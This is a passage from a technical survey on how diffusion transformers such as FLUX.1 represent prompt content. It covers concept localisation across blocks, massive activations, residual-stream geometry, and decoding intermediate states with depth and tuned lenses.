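5. They check whether Batman still appears, using CLIP and a vision-language model, LLaVA. For artistic styles they use a separate measure of style similarity.

The contribution of text token j to image token i in step 2 is

c(i, j) = ‖ Σ_h a_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h ‖

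where a_h is the attention weight in head h, v_h is the value vector of the text token, W_h is the head's output matrix, and the bars denote length. Suppose one head adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), and the contribution is 5. If the second head added (−3, 0) instead, the contribution would be 0 although both heads attend to the word. The formula therefore measures what attention delivers, and an attention map alone would miss the cancellation.

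The location depends on the kind of knowledge. In FLUX.1, swapping the text in just two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Characters, landmarks and celebrities faded more than animals did, which suggests that information about animals is spread more widely. The location also depends on the model. Zarei and colleagues found that the selected blocks cluster in a narrow part of SANA and are more scattered in PixArt-α.

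Concepts of the same kind also differ in how many blocks they need. The unmodified PixArt-α could reproduce the styles of 156 artists well enough for the style measure to recognise them. After a swap in four of its 28 blocks, 32 were still recognisable. Picasso's style required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve, over two-fifths of the network. The researchers asked GPT-4o what distinguished the groups, and its answer was that abstract and simple styles needed fewer blocks than detailed and textured ones. This is suggestive, but a language model's output about lists of painters is weak evidence.

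On PixArt-α, the researchers compared the ranking with a search through every run of six neighbouring blocks. The best run lowered style similarity by 0.081, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070. The ranking needs about 1/28 of the compute and gets most of the effect, but the search found a better set even though it covered only neighbouring blocks. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen sets of six, so it doesn't show how much of the effect any six blocks would produce. In FLUX.1, the swap leaves the CLIP summary unchanged, so the concept can still reach the model through it.

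Zarei and colleagues also retrained selected blocks of PixArt-α. Retraining five blocks removed an artist's style about as well as retraining all 28, with less damage to other styles. Localisation is therefore useful for editing a model, but this result does not show that the five blocks store the style. The style could be stored elsewhere and only pass through them.

Swapping prompts can only show which layers control details that the prompt specifies. The prompt "a photo of a person" leaves open whether the model generates a man or a woman. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict such outcomes from each layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net, activations after self-attention, where image positions exchange information, predicted the outcome better than activations after cross-attention to the prompt.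 In SANA, they changed the person's gender by intervening only in the six of 20 self-attention layers whose activations best predicted it. This disturbed the background less than intervening in all 20. The evidence from SANA consists of example pictures, but it suggests that blocks other than those that handle the prompt's words also help determine content.

### Early blocks or late blocks?

Step 2 of the ranking assumes that a block matters for a concept if its image tokens take a lot from the concept's words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, give a reason to doubt this. They ran Qwen-Image on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied attention queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, head by head. Copying the heads that attend most to the prompt's words did not turn the apple into a banana.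 When they started with the heads that attend least to those words, copying about 18% of the model's 1,440 heads was enough to do it. This result may not apply to the ranking, because their measure uses attention weights alone, unlike the formula above, and Qwen-Image is a different model.

The effect of copying heads depended heavily on their depth. Of the roughly 270 effective heads, 89 were in the first ten blocks, 96 in the middle forty and 85 in the last ten. Copying only the early heads changed the fruit cleanly. Copying the middle ones left it almost unchanged, and copying the late ones changed it but distorted the picture. The groups are nearly equal in size, so the difference comes from the heads' location rather than their number. The experiment covers one pair of fruits and a single denoising step, so it doesn't test relations or style.

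The same team found that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first block. From then on, the image tokens hold information about the object, and some text tokens receive it back from them. This could explain why Qwen-Image still works when the text is zeroed in its middle blocks, since the image tokens already hold the information removed from the text.

Early blocks don't determine the content in every task. *TReFT* (2025) describes a transformer adapted to turn one picture into another in a single step, for example by changing a horse into a zebra. The states after the first 30 blocks changed only slightly, and the zebra emerged in the last eight. Removing the text branch from early blocks did little harm. This model starts from a finished picture instead of noise, so its early blocks can mainly process the horse, and later blocks can apply the prompt. The depth at which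 a model applies the prompt seems to depend on the task as well as the architecture.

### Position and content

*FreeFlux* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines what guides attention between image tokens in each block, leaving aside the words of the prompt. FLUX.1 encodes position with rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the picture. Two tokens can therefore have a high attention score because their content is similar, because of their relative positions, or both.

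To separate these, the team removed or shifted the keys' positions in one block at a time and left the queries unchanged. In a 1024 × 1024 picture, positions run from (0, 0) to (63, 63), and a shift of ten makes the keys run from (10, 10) to (73, 73). No key then has the same position as a query in the top-left corner. The team compared each result with the original picture pixel by pixel, using 50 prompts with five seeds each.

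Block 2 depended most on position. Removing the positions there severely degraded the picture, and shifting them produced stripes. Block 0 depended on position least, and changing its positions left the picture almost identical. Yet skipping block 0 leaves only noise, so how important a block seems depends on what the experimenter disturbs. The team found no simple relation between a block's dependence on position and its depth.

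Wei and colleagues used the results to choose blocks for each type of edit. To add an object, they copied keys and values from the source picture in seven position-dependent blocks. To change a pose, they copied them in 13 blocks that depend more on content. Using the seven position-dependent blocks to change a pose lowered the directional score from 0.153 to 0.057, because the editor mostly reproduced the source. Using the content blocks to add an object hardly affected the directional score (0.198 instead of 0.202), but similarity to the source fell from 0.974 to 0.926.

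A block that is insensitive to shifted positions may not be "content-dependent", because a block whose attention contributes little would also be insensitive to them. The editing results are better evidence that the two groups of blocks have different functions, and they are directly relevant to the claim about meaning. Which blocks "control" the picture depends on whether the user wants to preserve where things are or how they look.

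### Bringing out rare combinations

In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) strengthened the text in every block and found that it helped. This suggests that more than a few blocks can use the prompt's meaning, because otherwise strengthening the text everywhere should be pointless or harmful, as it was in the *TexTailor* control. They wanted to explain why a model that easily draws "a child riding a swing" fails on "a carrot riding a swing", although it can draw both carrots and swings. They hypothesized that the text states contain the rare combination but don't keep the tokens distinct enough for the model to draw it.

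Their method finds the main directions along which the text states vary and stretches the states along them by a factor of 1.3, before each joint attention at every denoising step. This moves tokens such as "tower" and "water" further apart. The change persists after normalisation, which would cancel a uniform scaling of every vector. Stretching alone moved the text away from the prompt's meaning in about a quarter of 500 seeds. To counter this, a second step rotates the leading minor direction towards the difference between the encodings of the prompt and an empty prompt.

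The method needs no training. On RareBench, a set of unusual prompts for which GPT-4o scores the generated images, it raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 58.1 to 79.2 for unusual properties of a single object and from 48.1 to 68.1 for relations between objects. But it lowered FLUX.1 schnell's score from 78.1 to 72.3 for complex scenes with several objects. On the ordinary prompts of GenEval, FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 0.22 to 0.39 for position but fell from 0.79 to 0.70 for colour.

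Kang and colleagues changed every block, so these results can't show which blocks were responsible. The results do show that the *TexTailor* control collapsed because of how *TexTailor* strengthened the text, not because most blocks can't tolerate stronger text. When Kang and colleagues removed the strongest shared directions from the text states, the model produced noise. A direction, like a block, can be necessary for forming an image without representing anything particular in it.

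### Comparing the lists

The studies single out these blocks of FLUX.1-dev:

| Study | Reason for singling out the blocks | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Avrahami and colleagues | Skipping the block changes the picture most | 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54, 56 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | Removing the block lowers the scores most | 0 to 5, 18 and late blocks |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | Zeroing the text does most damage | Mainly 0 to 20 |
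| Li, Yang and colleagues | Chosen for strengthening the text | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 |
| Wei and colleagues | Attention depends most on position | 1, 2, 4, 26, 30, 54, 55 |
| Wei and colleagues | Attention depends more on content | 0, 7, 8, 9, 10, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 45, 50, 56 |

Zarei and colleagues have no row because their selection changes with the concept, and Kang and colleagues have none because they intervene everywhere.

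The two experiments that remove whole blocks agree well. Both find that the start and end of the network and block 18 are sensitive. The vital blocks also tend to use position either heavily or very little. Eight of the ten are on one of the two *FreeFlux* lists, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Three of those eight depend on position and five on content, so the vital blocks don't all do the same kind of work. Only blocks 2 and 17 are both vital and among those chosen for strengthening the text.

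Researchers agree more about which regions of the model matter than about which individual blocks do. The first third of FLUX.1-dev, roughly its double-stream part, appears to add much of the prompt's content to the image, although the zeroing experiment probably overstates this effect. Late blocks matter more for detail. Some concepts, such as copyrighted characters, depend heavily on a few blocks, but those blocks differ between concepts, and other concepts are spread across many blocks.

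On balance, the evidence is therefore against the claim that a few vital layers control most of the meaning in FLUX.1-dev. The vital-layer experiment showed only that the finished picture is unusually sensitive to the loss of about ten blocks. A direct test would combine two of the methods above by swapping in a neutral prompt in the ten vital blocks, then doing the same with many random sets of ten. It would measure both whether the concept disappears and whether the rest of the picture stays the same. If the vital set removed concepts of all six kinds far more reliably than the random sets, the stronger claim would be worth reconsidering.

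## Is the residual stream shaped like a language model's?

All four methods read or change the residual stream, so they depend on how long its vectors are and which of the 3,072 channels (the individual numbers in each token's vector) hold large values. FLUX.1 resembles language models in some of these respects, but it differs in ways that make the lengths of vectors and the similarities between them easy to misread.

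### How long the vectors are

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, measured the norm (length) of the vectors in FLUX.1 across blocks and denoising steps. The norms generally grow with each denoising step, by about a factor of ten overall. The text vectors also become much longer at block 18, the last double-stream block. The team suggests that this jump may mark a distinct stage of processing, but did not test this.

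As with the doubled text states in *TexTailor*, normalisation cancels the extra length whenever a block takes the text states as input, but an update of the same size changes the direction of a longer vector less.

*Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for SiT-XL/2, a smaller transformer with 28 blocks that generates pictures from category labels. The typical size of the numbers in its stream, measured as their root mean square, rises from about 15.5 after the first block to about 1,576 after the last.

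Suppose an experimenter adds a vector at right angles to the state, with entries of typical size 10. If it is added after the first block, the vector is 65% as long as the state and turns the state by 33 degrees. If it is added after the last block, it is 0.6% as long and turns the state by less than half a degree. A steering strength that works in one block may therefore do nothing in another.

The same problem affects the model's own blocks. Each block receives a normalised input but adds its output to a stream that keeps growing, so later blocks need larger outputs to have the same influence. Researchers had already described this effect in language models and call it PreNorm dilution.

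### A few directions hold most of the variance

Shabalin and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In FLUX.1, a few dozen directions account for most of the variance. The researchers say this would be unusually uneven for a text model. Because of it, they had to rescale the states before training sparse autoencoders. The directions also line up with single channels, which they found perplexing because a network could just as well spread each direction over many channels.

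They conjecture that the directions may be related to the outlier dimensions others have found in language models, or may encode positions in the picture, the noise in the latent, or CLIP image embeddings. However, the CLIP vector that FLUX.1 receives summarizes the prompt, not an image.

The noise explanation fits the number of directions. The model builds each image token from only 64 numbers, so the noise can vary along at most 64 directions when it enters the stream. But noise doesn't explain why the directions line up with single channels or, as Shabalin and colleagues point out, why the features they found there were interpretable.

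A method that reproduces most of the variance can therefore miss much of what the model represents. For example, 30 of the stream's 3,072 directions might hold 90% of the variance, while the difference between a cat and a dog lies entirely in the other 3,042. A reconstruction that kept only those 30 directions would reproduce 90% of the variance but lose that difference.

### Channels that are always large

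Some channels stand out for the size of their values rather than their variance. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) defines a massive activation as a value about 100 times the median magnitude. These values occur in channels 154 and 1446 in FLUX.1, and only in channel 676 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The team found none in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net.

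Language models have massive activations too, but mostly at special tokens, such as the one that starts the text. In FLUX.1 they occur at every image token. Across an image's tokens, the two channels with these activations average 40.66 and −31.62, while the tenth-largest channel averages −0.41.

The massive channels can distort cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, by making two states look alike even when everything else has changed. For example, suppose the states after two blocks both have 40 and −30 in the massive channels, while the remaining 3,070 channels form vectors of length 20 that are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity is still (40² + 30²) / (40² + 30² + 20²) = 2,500 / 2,900, or about 0.86. If the remaining parts had length 50, it would be 0.5.

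The same thing happens between tokens, and cosine similarity on the raw states hides information that is in the stream. Gan and colleagues measured the effect by marking a point on one object, such as a bird's beak, and comparing FLUX.1's states to find the matching point in another picture. On SPair-71k, a standard test set, comparing raw states found 29.9% of the points. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the team passed the states through the model's own adaptive normalisation, and to 67.1% when they also zeroed the channels that were still too large.

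They also concluded that massive channels hold little local information, because the channels' values vary little between tokens relative to their average. This is convincing for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the channel averages −44.51 with a spread of only 0.50, but less so for FLUX.1, where the spreads are 3.99 and 8.50, larger than the tenth channel's 3.16. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later extension by the same group, found that massive channels do form structured maps of the picture, so it keeps these maps but scales them down.

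### The denoising step changes the stream and how blocks read it

The massive channels coincide with peaks in the gates, which scale what each block adds to each channel. If each of 57 blocks added 0.7 to the same channel, the total would be about 40. Large gate values could plausibly cause the massive channels in this way, but the only evidence is that the two coincide.

The gates depend on both the denoising step and the prompt, but the step affects massive activations far more. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, ran Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,000 prompts. The massive value stayed near 150 across prompts but grew steadily as the noise decreased. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed the same pattern. A direction computed from the difference between an early and a late step may therefore mostly reflect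 the amount of noise.

The scales and shifts change with the step too, so even an identical state can have a different effect at two steps. Suppose two coordinates of a normalised state are 3 and 1. At a noisy step, the block multiplies them by 0.2 and 2, which gives 0.6 and 2, so the second coordinate dominates the block's input. At a cleaner step, it multiplies both by 1, so the first coordinate dominates. The block also multiplies a fixed steering vector by these factors, so the vector's effect can be strong at one step and weak at another.

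The matching task shows how much the denoising step matters for reading the stream. With scales and shifts computed from the step alone, FLUX.1's states matched 60.9% of the points. With scales and shifts computed from the prompt alone, they matched 20.3%, fewer than the raw states did.

The vector that produces these factors is also uneven. In the models that *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines, it has 1,152 entries, of which only 1% to 2% (about 12 to 23) are large, typically 5 to 8 in size. The rest are between about 0.001 and 0.1, so a few entries largely determine the scales and shifts.

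### Do the large channels carry detail or meaning?

The local-detail study set massive channels to zero in a single block to find out what they do. Textures, eyes and hair deteriorated, while the objects, colours and layout stayed the same. The altered pictures won 46% and 51% of comparisons with the originals on two measures of prompt match, but only 3% and 8% on two measures of visual quality. Zeroing the same number of other channels, chosen at random, had almost no effect. Gan and colleagues conclude that massive activations produce fine detail and have little to do with meaning.

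The random channels are a weak control because their values are much smaller. Zeroing a massive channel also affects all the others through normalisation. In the example above, the state has length 54 with the two massive channels and 20 without them. Normalisation brings both versions to the same length, so zeroing the two massive channels makes the remaining ones 2.7 times larger. This change of scale may cause part of the loss of detail. Setting the massive channels to their average value instead of zero would largely avoid the problem.

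The group also used the prediction without massive activations for guidance, just as skip-layer guidance uses a prediction made with some blocks skipped. On a version of FLUX.1-dev running without ordinary guidance, this raised an aesthetic score from 5.50 to 6.13 and a measure of prompt match from 57.6 to 80.6. Such a large improvement in prompt match would be surprising if the massive channels affected only detail, although sharper objects may also be easier for the measure to detect.

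In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite, that these channels carry meaning. They ranked the channels by the size of their average value and set the top ones to zero in every block and at every step. Picture quality and prompt match fell sharply in FLUX.1, FLUX.2 klein, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, while zeroing the lowest-ranked channels had little effect. The two results are compatible, because damage in every block at every step is far more severe than damage in one block. As with skipped blocks, the collapse shows only that the model needs these channels, which doesn't establish that they carry meaning.

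Better evidence comes from the location of the large values. Turri and colleagues sorted FLUX.2 klein's image tokens into two groups by their values in the 12 top channels. The groups roughly separated the main subject from the background. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap with a reference outline reached about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 lowest-ranked channels. The top channels therefore contain information about where the subject is, though the team notes that they don't contain information about what it is.

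The team then tried to transfer content between two pictures generated from the same noise with different prompts. In the middle blocks, they copied the top 1,024 channels from the first run into the second, but only where the first picture's subject was. The results combined both pictures. However, 1,024 channels are a third of FLUX.1's stream, which is more than a few, and other channels worked nearly as well. The scores below multiply the result's similarity to one picture by its similarity to the other, so a high score means it resembles both.

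| Model | Top 1,024 channels | Lowest 1,024 | Random 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 20.1 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.2 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| SANA 1.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 16.0 |

Only Qwen-Image shows a large advantage for the top channels. In the Flux models and SANA, content seems to be spread across many channels, and the choice of region matters more. Removing the restriction to the subject's location lowered schnell's score from 20.1 to 3.0, because the result became almost a copy of the first picture. For FLUX.1, there is much stronger evidence that massive channels are necessary for a good picture than that they hold its meaning.

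### Are neighbouring blocks redundant?

Xu and colleagues found that the states after neighbouring blocks in SiT-XL/2 have a cosine similarity above 0.9 throughout the deeper part of the network. They interpret this as redundancy, which would fit the success of compression methods that merge or remove blocks.

However, a block can change the state substantially even when its input and output have high cosine similarity. If a state has length 100 and a block adds a vector of length 48 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 100 / √(100² + 48²), or 0.90. The block would look redundant even though the vector it added is almost half as long as the original state. Massive channels, if present, raise the similarity further. Similarity can suggest which blocks to try removing, but finding out whether the model needs them requires removing them.

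### Replacing plain addition

Xu and colleagues also trained a version of SiT-XL/2 without an ordinary residual stream. Their replacement, Diffusion-Adaptive Routing, gives each attention or feed-forward part a weighted average of the earlier outputs instead of their plain sum:

h_ℓ = Σ_i a_i,ℓ(t) · v_i

Here v_i is the output of an earlier part, and the learned weights a_i,ℓ sum to 1 and can change with the denoising step t. If three earlier outputs are 1, 2 and 6 at some coordinate, plain addition always gives 9, while weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 2.3, and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 4.7. To save memory, the main version keeps only one output from each earlier group of four parts.

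The replacement reached an FID of 7.56 after 600,000 training iterations, against 9.67 for the standard model after 1.75 million. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. One variant beat the standard model's score after 200,000 iterations. A wider standard model with more parameters scored 10.85 after a million iterations, so the gain doesn't come from size. With the replacement, each training iteration took about 6% longer and needed 28% more memory.

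Letting the weights depend on the denoising step lowered the FID from 11.51 to 7.97 at 400,000 iterations. Attention Residuals, a similar method designed for language models, scored 8.71 at best.

The benefit nearly vanishes with guidance, which people normally use when generating pictures, with an FID of 2.08 for the replacement and 2.15 for the standard model. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, the standard model was slightly better, at 2.06 against 2.23, though it had trained for almost three times as long. The main advantage is therefore faster training. The team also added the method to Qwen-Image while training it to generate in four steps, and the resulting pictures stayed somewhat closer to the original model's. They have not used the method to train a model of that size from scratch.

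If developers adopt such designs, interpretability methods will need to change. In FLUX.1, a vector added after block 10 stays in the running sum for all later blocks. With learned routing, each part builds its input from earlier outputs, so a vector added to one part's input reaches later parts only through that part's output. The experimenter would have to add the vector to a stored output, and its strength would depend on the weight each later part gives that output at each step.

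## Can intermediate states be decoded into pictures?

The depth lens, the image counterpart of the logit lens, applies FLUX.1's output head to the state after any block. The plain version needs no training, but its pictures are easy to misread.

### Two kinds of preview

A 28-step generation with FLUX.1 gives 28 estimates of the clean image, one per denoising step, and decoding them into previews is routine. All 57 blocks contribute to each estimate, so the previews can show at which step a dog appears but not which block produced it.

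The depth lens decodes the state after each block within a single denoising step. Doing this for all 57 blocks at every step of a 28-step generation would produce 28 × 57 = 1,596 images, which form a grid with depth along one side and denoising steps along the other.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies four diffusion language models, which produce text over many denoising steps. It decodes the intermediate state at each depth and step, then counts how many positions already have the word that appears in the finished text. There is no equally simple test for whether a decoded intermediate picture matches the finished one.

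### How the depth lens works

The output head of DiT has two parts, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes. A final adaptive normalisation rescales each token, and a linear layer turns the token into a patch of the output. The head of FLUX.1 follows the same pattern. If h_ℓ is the state of an image token after block ℓ, the depth lens computes

v_ℓ = W · [(1 + γ) ⊙ LN(h_ℓ) + β] + b

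Here γ and β are the head's own scales and shifts, W is its matrix, and b is a constant. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model at time t as far as block ℓ and take the image tokens.
2. Apply the final normalisation, with the scales and shifts for that time and prompt.
3. Apply the linear layer and put the patches back in their places. This gives the velocity v_ℓ.
4. Compute the clean estimate x_t − t·v_ℓ.
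5. Turn this estimate into pixels with the autoencoder's decoder.

After block 56, the procedure gives the model's ordinary clean estimate, which is a useful check that the code is right.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Shabalin and colleagues point out that ordinary normalisation already makes models harder to interpret because it is nonlinear, and that dependence on the time and the prompt could make this worse. *Steering Without Breaking* addresses this with a second, "conditioned" lens for the two models that receive the noise level as an input. This lens applies the model's whole output head, including the adaptive normalisation, while the simpler lens applies only the output matrix.

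The lens also treats the contributions of all remaining layers as zero, a strong assumption that *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes for early decoding in language models. In FLUX.1, reading the state after block 30 is the same computation as bypassing blocks 31 to 56 together for one step. A poor picture may only mean that the output head has received a state unlike those in training, as a later block can after a bypass.

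The architecture does not guarantee that the intermediate pictures will make sense. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) gives the equations for how attention and the feed-forward layers update the stream, and notes that they do not establish that each update estimates a clean patch. Because the training loss is computed only on the final output, the intermediate states could be unrecognizable when decoded through most of the network's depth.

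### Noise can fade without the picture improving

Even a sensible-looking series of pictures can mislead. In the earlier example, one latent number has a clean value of 0.5 and noise of −1, so at t = 0.8 its noisy value is −0.7 and the correct velocity is −1.5. If the lens gives a velocity with the correct sign but half the size, −0.75, the estimate of the clean value is −0.7 + 0.8 × 0.75 = −0.1, which lies between the noisy value and the clean one.

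If the lens finds the right velocity at strength s, the estimate is

x_t − t·s·v = (1 − s)·x_t + s·x_0

This is a weighted average of the noisy and clean latents. It is also the value the latent would have at time t·(1 − s), because x_t moves in a straight line.

| Strength of the velocity | Velocity found | Clean estimate | Time at which the latent has this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
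| 0.25 | −0.375 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | −1.125 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If block 10 already had the perfect velocity at quarter strength and later blocks only made it larger, the depth lens would show a noisy picture that gradually clears. This would look exactly as if the model were removing noise block by block, even though the content of the picture was already complete at block 10.

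Strength can grow in this way even though normalisation cancels the growth in the length of the states, because it depends on how much of the state the output head can read. Suppose the readable part has length 3 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so the readable part is 60% as long as the whole state. If later blocks lengthen the two parts to 12 and 5, the total is 13 and the ratio rises to 92%. After normalisation, the decoded velocity is about half as large again, with the same direction. FLUX.1's two massive channels could have this effect, since they account for much of a token's length.

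This problem arises because FLUX.1 predicts a velocity. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, point out that the clean estimate contains the noisy input, so the network's output has to cancel that input's noise. A network that predicts the clean image directly does not have to do this. At half strength, its lens would give 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the picture would be fainter but have no added noise.

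Networks that predict noise or velocity must carry information about the noise through their layers. Researchers demonstrated this burden by training small transformers on ImageNet photographs, passing each patch of 768 numbers through a layer of 128. The network that predicted the clean image reached an FID of 9.13 (lower is better). Velocity prediction scored 177.20 and noise prediction 412.11, because the narrow layer had discarded noise that these networks needed to reproduce. In a second experiment, the researchers left out the narrow layer and widened a noise-predicting network from 768 to 1,536 numbers per token. A linear readout of the final state could then recover 99% of the noisy input's variance, up from 78%, and the pictures improved.

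We should therefore not expect the residual stream of such a model to become a clean picture in later layers. FLUX.1's final state has to yield ε − x_0, which includes the noise ε, so noise in an intermediate state may be something the output needs. The stream has ample room to carry it, because each image token begins as 64 numbers and the stream has 3,072 dimensions per token.

### Measuring direction and size separately

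Two numbers can replace the visual impression. With v for the model's final velocity and v_ℓ for the velocity that the lens finds, they are

direction = (v_ℓ · v) / (‖v_ℓ‖ ‖v‖)

strength = (v_ℓ · v) / (v · v)

Suppose v is (−1.5, 2), which has length 2.5. A lens reading of (−0.75, 1) has a direction score of 1 and a strength score of 0.5, so its content is right and only its size is wrong. A reading of (2, 1.5) is as long as v but has a score of 0 for both direction and strength. Ordinary squared error mixes the two properties, so the half-strength reading has the same error, 1.56, as a full-length reading that points 29 degrees away from v.

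Agreement in direction can also be misleading, because much of the velocity is noise that the model received as input. At the first denoising step, the input is pure noise, and the best velocity is that noise minus a blurry average picture. If a lens only copied the input, its output would point in nearly the right direction but contain no picture. The experimenter should therefore also decode the state before block 0 and count only the improvement over that baseline.

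### Text tokens and learned lenses

The depth lens works only for image tokens because the output head never receives text tokens. Applying the head to the token for "dog" would still produce 64 numbers, but they would not correspond to any location in the picture, and nothing in training would have given them a meaning.

Even for image tokens, the output head may be the wrong tool at early depths. In language models, the plain logit lens has a bias, as Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It systematically gives some words more probability than the final layer does. Their tuned lens first passes the state through a learned map, with a separate map for each layer. *LatentLens* (2026) gives the formula as

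ĥ = h + M·h + c

The matrix M starts at zero, so the lens starts as the plain logit lens. Training then adjusts M and c to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

A version for FLUX.1 would minimise the squared difference between the decoded velocity and the final one. Each map would have about 9.4 million weights and would need either the time t as an input or a separate version for each range of steps, because the states change so much during generation. Such a lens could correct the half-strength problem by enlarging the velocity, and could also undo the kind of rotation between blocks that makes the plain lens fail.

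However, a learned lens can add content that the state doesn't contain. Suppose the state after block 5 records that the scene is a beach but nothing about the sky. Most beach pictures in the training set have blue at the top, so the lens lowers its error by making the top blue. A viewer would wrongly conclude that block 5 had already determined the colour of the sky. The lens's constant term c can also add the average training picture to every output. A more powerful map makes this worse, and a deep enough network could learn to perform the remaining blocks' computation. An important control is to train the same kind of map on the state before block 0, which contains only the noisy latent.

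Which lens to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the plain logit lens because it examines how close each state is to a readable answer, whereas a tuned lens estimates what the state would become after further processing. A tuned lens doesn't always improve on the plain one. *LatentLens* trained tuned lenses on the image tokens that some language models accept as input. They did worse than the plain lens for three of the four model combinations tested and made 1.8 percentage points more tokens interpretable for the fourth.

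A successful readout doesn't show that the model uses what the lens finds. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a language model that answers a question in two stages. The intermediate answer was readable at two tokens, but editing the states showed that the model used it at only one of them. The tool also offers a Jacobian lens, which translates a state using the average effect of small changes at that layer on the top layer. It often reads an idea several layers earlier than the logit lens. Adapting it to FLUX.1 would require choosing which denoising steps to average over.

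### A test on Qwen-Image-Edit

Searches turned up no systematic depth-lens study of FLUX.1. The nearest direct test uses Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor with 60 double-stream blocks. In *Inline Critic Steers Image Editing*, Kang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) froze the editor and attached small readout networks after nine evenly spaced blocks, from the 6th to the 54th. Each readout has an adaptive normalisation and three feed-forward layers, which makes it a more flexible version of the tuned lens. The team trained the readouts to predict the true velocity, which is known during training, rather than the editor's own output.

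Each readout then generated complete pictures by supplying the velocity at every denoising step. On 400 samples, only readouts from the last few blocks produced pictures competitive with the editor's own. Most of the network's depth therefore seems to go into preparation that even a trained readout can't turn into a good picture.

But the pictures don't show what a state contains at a single step, because mistakes accumulate. If a readout makes a small mistake at the first step, the second step starts from a worse latent. The readout after block 30 might give a reasonable estimate from a latent produced by the full model and still generate a bad picture on its own. Decoding all nine readouts at the same step of one ordinary generation would separate each readout's error at that step from the error accumulated over earlier steps.

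The researchers also mapped each readout's errors across the picture and compared this map with the one for the final output. By the 6th block, the rank correlation between the two maps was already 0.83, where 1 would mean that they order the regions identically from easiest to hardest. The correlation rose steadily with depth. Kang, Zhan and colleagues conclude that the location of the model's errors is settled long before the model can produce a good picture.

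This may reflect the task more than the model's states. An edit leaves much of the source picture unchanged, and copying a plain wall should be easier for any predictor than drawing a new face. Even a weak readout would then make most of its errors in the same places as the full model. A readout attached before the first block would show how much of the 0.83 comes from the input alone.

The team applied this finding by adding one learned token to the editor. The token first learns to predict the error maps from the states in the middle of the network, and further training lets it influence the image tokens. On RISEBench, a set of edits that require reasoning, this raised the score from 9.2 to 18.6. Error prediction accounts for only part of such gains. In a smaller comparison on another benchmark, ImgEdit, the original editor scored 4.171 and the full method scored 4.252. An extra token trained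 without error prediction produced about half of that improvement, with a score of 4.214.

### Models trained to stop early

Decoding intermediate states can speed up generation. If the state after block 20, for example, already gives a good velocity, the model can skip the remaining blocks. *AdaDiff* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds an output head after every layer, along with a small module that estimates how uncertain the head's prediction is. At each denoising step, the model stops at the first layer whose uncertainty falls below a threshold. This cut generation time by at least 40% with little loss of quality.

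Tang and colleagues motivate the method by comparing each layer's output with that of the final layer. In transformers with 13 and 21 layers, the squared error fell sharply over the first layers and then levelled off. They take this to suggest that early layers can give results comparable to those of later ones. But squared error depends on both the direction and the size of the outputs, so the early fall could come partly from outputs growing to the right scale.

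*DuoDiff* (2024) notes that the 13-layer model is a U-ViT, which has long connections from its early layers to its late ones, somewhat like a U-Net. FLUX.1 lacks these connections, so its intermediate states may behave differently.

Stopping early to save computation is also harder with a denoiser than with a model that makes only one pass. Earlier methods gave each layer's error equal weight in training. According to Tang and colleagues, this fails for denoisers because the losses from stopping early build up over the steps. They instead gave more weight to the layers and steps where the estimated uncertainty was low.

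*AdaDiff* trains the heads together with the rest of the network, which makes the intermediate states more decodable than they would otherwise be. Its results therefore can't show what an ordinary denoiser represents at the same depth. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives direct evidence that training with an extra head changes the intermediate states. When a head added after block 4 of a pixel-generating transformer had to predict the image, it pulled the intermediate features towards drawing pixels, and layers 5 to 8 became less spatially structured than in the same model without the head.

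### Early outputs as a bad example

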